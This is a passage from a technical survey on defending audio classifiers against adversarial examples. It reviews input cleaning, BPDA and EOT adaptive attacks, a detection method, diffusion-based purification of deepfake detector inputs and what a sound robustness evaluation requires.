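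Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still reached fooling scores above 0.9 against every network. This is weak evidence against the defence, because no classifier can withstand an unlimited attacker. The scores of about 0.5 to 0.6 reported earlier came from attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 3, which is small for such large images. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over all the pixels, changes each one by 0.0027, less than one 8-bit level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

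The two robustness measures also favour different networks. AlexNet had the lowest average fooling score under the fixed limit, but ResNet-56 most often had the largest increase in the perturbation needed to fool it. The second measure compares each network with the same network without adversarial training, so one that was initially very easy to fool can show a large increase and still be less robust than another.

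Accuracy fell here but rose for birds, possibly because the bird classifiers were tested on recordings from new places and equipment. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues took their test clips from the same collections as the training clips, so accidental clues in the training data would usually have helped on the test too.

The training methods differed too. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues describe adding attacked spectrograms to the originals, but the loss they adopt, J′ = J(x′), counts only the attacked ones. Heinrich and colleagues used TRADES, which keeps a separate loss term for correct answers on clean spectrograms. They also perturbed the weights and used a newer network. Neither group tested its classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar recordings, so their results don't show whether the same adversarial training can lower accuracy on one and raise it on the other.

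## Cleaning, checking or re-encoding the input

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can still process each recording before classifying it. If x is the recording, g the processing step and f the classifier, the protected system computes f(g(x)). The processing should destroy the perturbation but keep enough of the sound to classify. Some edits that help fraudsters evade detectors of synthetic audio, such as MP3 compression and added noise, can also serve as this kind of defence.

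### Compression, smoothing and noise

Compression may discard a quiet perturbation along with other faint sound. Resampling to a lower rate acts as a low-pass filter. Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or median of its neighbours, and quantisation rounds samples to a coarse grid. Adding noise can push an altered sound back across a nearby decision boundary without removing anything from it.

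Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, applied such edits to waveforms from the attacks on five sound classifiers described earlier. The attacks were generated without accounting for the edits. They do not mention whether the classifiers were pretrained.

| Edit | Altered clips restored to the correct label | Altered clips that kept the attack's label | Unaltered clips still classified correctly |
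|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 128 kbps | 15.7% | 83.7% | 99.9% |
| MP3, 48 kbps | 50.2% | 45.0% | 94.0% |
| Resampling to 16 kHz and back | 47.9% | 42.4% | 85.8% |
| Reverberation | 67.1% | 4.1% | 82.9% |
| White noise, 40 dB SNR | 63.7% | 31.7% | 97.9% |
| White noise, 20 dB SNR | 73.7% | 3.4% | 86.7% |

Noise at 40 dB offers the best trade-off here, since it causes errors on only 2% of the unaltered clips. With this noise added, 16% of DeepFool's adversarial clips kept their wrong labels, compared with 44% of those from the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which pushes sounds further past the decision boundary. Some types of sound fared much worse than average. For one classifier, neither reverberation nor the louder noise restored the correct label for any gunshot clip.

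An attacker who expects the input to be edited can use a louder perturbation. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner made attacks on a speech recogniser that survived added noise, at about 10 dB more distortion, and MP3 compression, at about 15 dB more. If sound classifiers behave similarly, a perturbation that starts at an SNR of 50 dB would still have an SNR of 35 to 40 dB after the same increase. Newly generated sounds are even harder to clean, because they contain no separate perturbation. Torp and colleagues resampled their generated sounds to 8 kHz and back, and about 74% still produced the chosen label on a public CLAP model.

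### Why hidden gradients make a defence look strong

Some processing steps block the gradient. Rounding a spectrogram to 8-bit pixels, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no information about which way to move. The attack then fails even though a small perturbation may still fool the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes two other causes of unusable gradients. Random processing makes each gradient unreliable, and a long chain of computations can make gradients vanish or explode.

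Their remedy for a blocked gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real processing step forwards, but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If g changes the input only slightly, the substitute can be the identity, which leaves the input as it is:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

When a defense processes the input randomly, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws of that processing. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Attackers also use it to prepare audio for playback, by averaging over room recordings.

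Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on hiding gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. One of the six was a set of input transformations for ImageNet classifiers, including JPEG compression. The strongest transformation had kept accuracy above 60% under earlier attacks, and the new attack reduced it to zero.

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 transformations against waveform attacks on a speaker recogniser that used MFCCs and a statistical model, with no image network. Most of the transformations failed once the attacker knew about them. BPDA easily defeated MP3 and AAC compression at variable bit rates, but it did not defeat compression at constant bit rates, which changes the sound too much for the identity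 function to approximate it well.

That exception is weaker than it sounds, because the five constant-rate methods kept accuracy at only 0 to 17% under ten-step PGD, even when the attacker was unaware of the defence. They did well mainly against very quiet Carlini–Wagner attacks, and an attacker who knew about the compression could still succeed against MP3 and AAC by making the perturbation 18 to 20 dB louder.

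A black-box attack also did better when it accounted for the defence, cutting accuracy with constant-rate AAC from 76.4% to 23.1%. BPDA had gained nothing against the same compression, probably because its gradients were poor, so its failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

### A support vector machine on processed spectrograms

In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, from 2019, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich replaced the end-to-end network with a series of separate steps:

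1. Convert the sound into DWT spectrograms on three magnitude scales and draw them in different colour maps.
2. Sharpen the fine detail with a filter.
3. Halve the image's dimensions with singular value decomposition, which writes the image as a sum of simple patterns and drops the weakest.
4. Smooth the result with a denoising autoencoder, a small network trained to restore corrupted images.
5. Divide the image into zones of 16 to 128 pixels and describe each with SURF, a hand-designed method that summarises local changes in brightness as 64 numbers.
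6. Group these descriptions into clusters and re-express each one by its distances from the cluster centres.
7. Classify the result with a support vector machine that has curved boundaries.

The paper compares this pipeline with a linear support vector machine and two image networks, which it calls pretrained without naming the pretraining data. All the attacks changed spectrograms. The table averages results over three datasets (ESC-10, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K) and two kinds of spectrogram input.

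| Classifier | Accuracy | Fooling rate, attacks designed for networks | Fooling rate, evasion attack designed for support vector machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 81.2% | 95.2% | 48.6% |
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 94.4% | 46.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 64.5% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| Full pipeline | 75.1% | 50.6% | 59.8% |

The paper also counts label flipping as an attack on support vector machines, and including it raises the pipeline's average fooling rate for that group to 61.9%. Label flipping corrupts the training labels rather than a sound, so it is not in the table. The pipeline lost the most accuracy on ESC-50, where it scored about 11 points below GoogLeNet.

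The comparison favours the pipeline because the attacks were not adapted to it. The team computed the network attacks on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, then fed the altered spectrograms to every classifier "in a black-box scenario", so the pipeline faced attacks made for the networks. The paper describes no attack that passes through all seven steps of the pipeline.

Assuming that every clip a classifier already got wrong stayed wrong, the network attacks turned 94% of GoogLeNet's correct answers into errors, compared with 48% for the linear support vector machine and 34% for the pipeline. Most of the apparent protection therefore came with the change to a different kind of classifier, before any cleaning steps were added. An attacker who knew the pipeline could attack it by using smooth substitutes for the SURF and clustering steps, or by querying the whole system to estimate gradients.

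Removing the autoencoder lowered robustness by 6.3 points against attacks on neural networks and 9.2 points against attacks on support vector machines, more than removing any other preprocessing step. Later defences use much larger generative models to clean the input.

### Detecting altered inputs

A detector leaves the sound unchanged and decides whether to reject it. One approach measures local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an input's nearest neighbours are spread out:

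LID(x) = −[(1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹, for i = 1 to k

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour. The score is high when most of the k neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. Athalye and colleagues found that a detector using this score missed adversarial images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, even when the attacker ignored the detector.

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich tried the measure on spectrograms of sounds altered by two attacks that exploit frequencies people can't hear. The detector's accuracy was 9 to 15%, and they concluded that the altered sounds resembled ordinary noisy ones. But the detector had only two classes to choose from, so reversing all its answers would have given at least 85% accuracy. An error in the labels or the reporting is a more likely explanation than undetectable attacks.

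### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise gradually. To purify a recording, the defender first adds noise:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

where z is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The model then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. With a = 0.99, a perturbation keeps 99.5% of its size, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. That is 20 times the largest change allowed by an attack with a budget of 0.005 per sample.

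In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to purify the input to spoken-command classifiers that take mel spectrograms. Purifying the waveform worked better than purifying the spectrogram. Their attacker altered the waveform using gradients computed through both the purifier and the spectrogram front end, but accuracy was still up to 20 percentage points higher than with existing defences. They do not mention ImageNet weights.

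Earlier work on images gives reason for caution about purifiers. PixelDefend used a generative model to make each input image more probable, and its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by using BPDA, which avoids computing gradients through the generative model. They also showed that a generative model can produce adversarial images, which even a perfect purifier would leave unchanged.

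### Purifying only suspicious recordings

Detectors of synthetic speech pose an extra problem, because strong purification can erase the traces of synthesis along with the attack. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore vary the strength. Their method, DGAP, works in three stages:

1. Purify the recording lightly and measure how far the detector's "genuine" score falls.
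2. Flag the recording if the fall exceeds μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for unattacked recordings and γ sets how strict the test is.
3. Purify flagged recordings strongly and pass the others to the detector unchanged.

DGAP's purifier works on STFT magnitudes in decibels. Kayhan and Yan made it by fine-tuning a public OpenAI image-generation model on 55,001 pieces of real and synthetic speech spectrograms. The three speech detectors, AASIST, RawGAT-ST and Res-TSSDNet, take waveforms and are not ImageNet classifiers. DGAP rebuilds each waveform with the phases of the submitted recording, so any part of the attack carried by those phases remains.

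The attacks changed the waveforms of 600 synthetic recordings. DGAP lowered the equal error rate, averaged over two versions of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, from 52.6% to 3.8% for AASIST, from 22.7% to 3.5% for RawGAT-ST and from 48.7% to 18.8% for Res-TSSDNet. Purifying every recording at one fixed strength gave error rates of 8.4%, 8.1% and 25.2%. DGAP raised the error rate on unattacked recordings by less than one point. But Kayhan and Yan tuned DGAP on the same three kinds of attack, so these results may overstate how well it works against unfamiliar ones.

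The attacker then takes the defence into account, using BPDA and EOT. The table shows equal error rates under PGD with a budget of 0.005 per sample.

| Defence | AASIST, unaware attacker | AASIST, aware attacker | RawGAT-ST, unaware attacker | RawGAT-ST, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.2% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Quantisation | 4.1% | 16.7% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Band-pass filter | 8.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 14.2% |
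| Fixed-strength purification | 9.2% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| DGAP | 4.3% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

DGAP lost most of its advantage against attacks that took it into account. It flagged only about a third of them, compared with at least 90% of the unaware attacks, because they kept the fall in score just below the threshold for flagging. Simple quantisation protected AASIST better than DGAP did. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP beat the band-pass filter by 0.8 points, or one recording out of 120.

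A stronger attacker would probably weaken the defence further. The test used 20 PGD steps, compared with 100 in the unaware attack on RawGAT-ST. It also treated the purifier as the identity, whereas Wu and colleagues computed gradients through theirs. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more random draws could have the same effect.

The method is also slow. On one workstation graphics card, an unattacked recording took 8 to 15 seconds on average and an attacked one took 31 to 52 seconds. Scoring and converting the audio took at most 0.05 seconds of that.

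### What a sound test requires

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of hidden gradients. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or black-box attacks may beat white-box ones. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A larger perturbation budget may not raise the attack's success rate, and an unlimited one may not bring it to 100%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still be weak, especially if it adds random noise inside the network.

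For a spectrogram classifier, the gradient has to pass back through the full front end and any cleaning before it. The tester should keep the real steps in the forward pass and use smooth substitutes only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes made the attack far weaker or useless.

The tester should also attack the waveform, because an attack on the spectrogram bypasses any defence that cleans the audio first. Altering the features and then rebuilding the audio is a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues tried this with Griffin-Lim against a defence that merges similar MFCC columns, and it worked less well than optimising the waveform with EOT. They also tested the saved 16-bit version of each altered recording.

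Several random starting points are necessary because a single search can get stuck. A clip should count as robust only if every type of attack fails on it from every start. If each start independently succeeded on half the clips, four starts together would succeed on 94%, but averaging their success rates would give 50%.

The attack's settings also need tuning. Chen and colleagues combined the column-merging defence with adversarial training on a small network that takes mel-type features and was not pretrained on ImageNet. Under 100-step PGD, the combination was 85.5% accurate, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training alone. When they strengthened the attack by varying its settings, the 32-point advantage shrank to less than 14 points.
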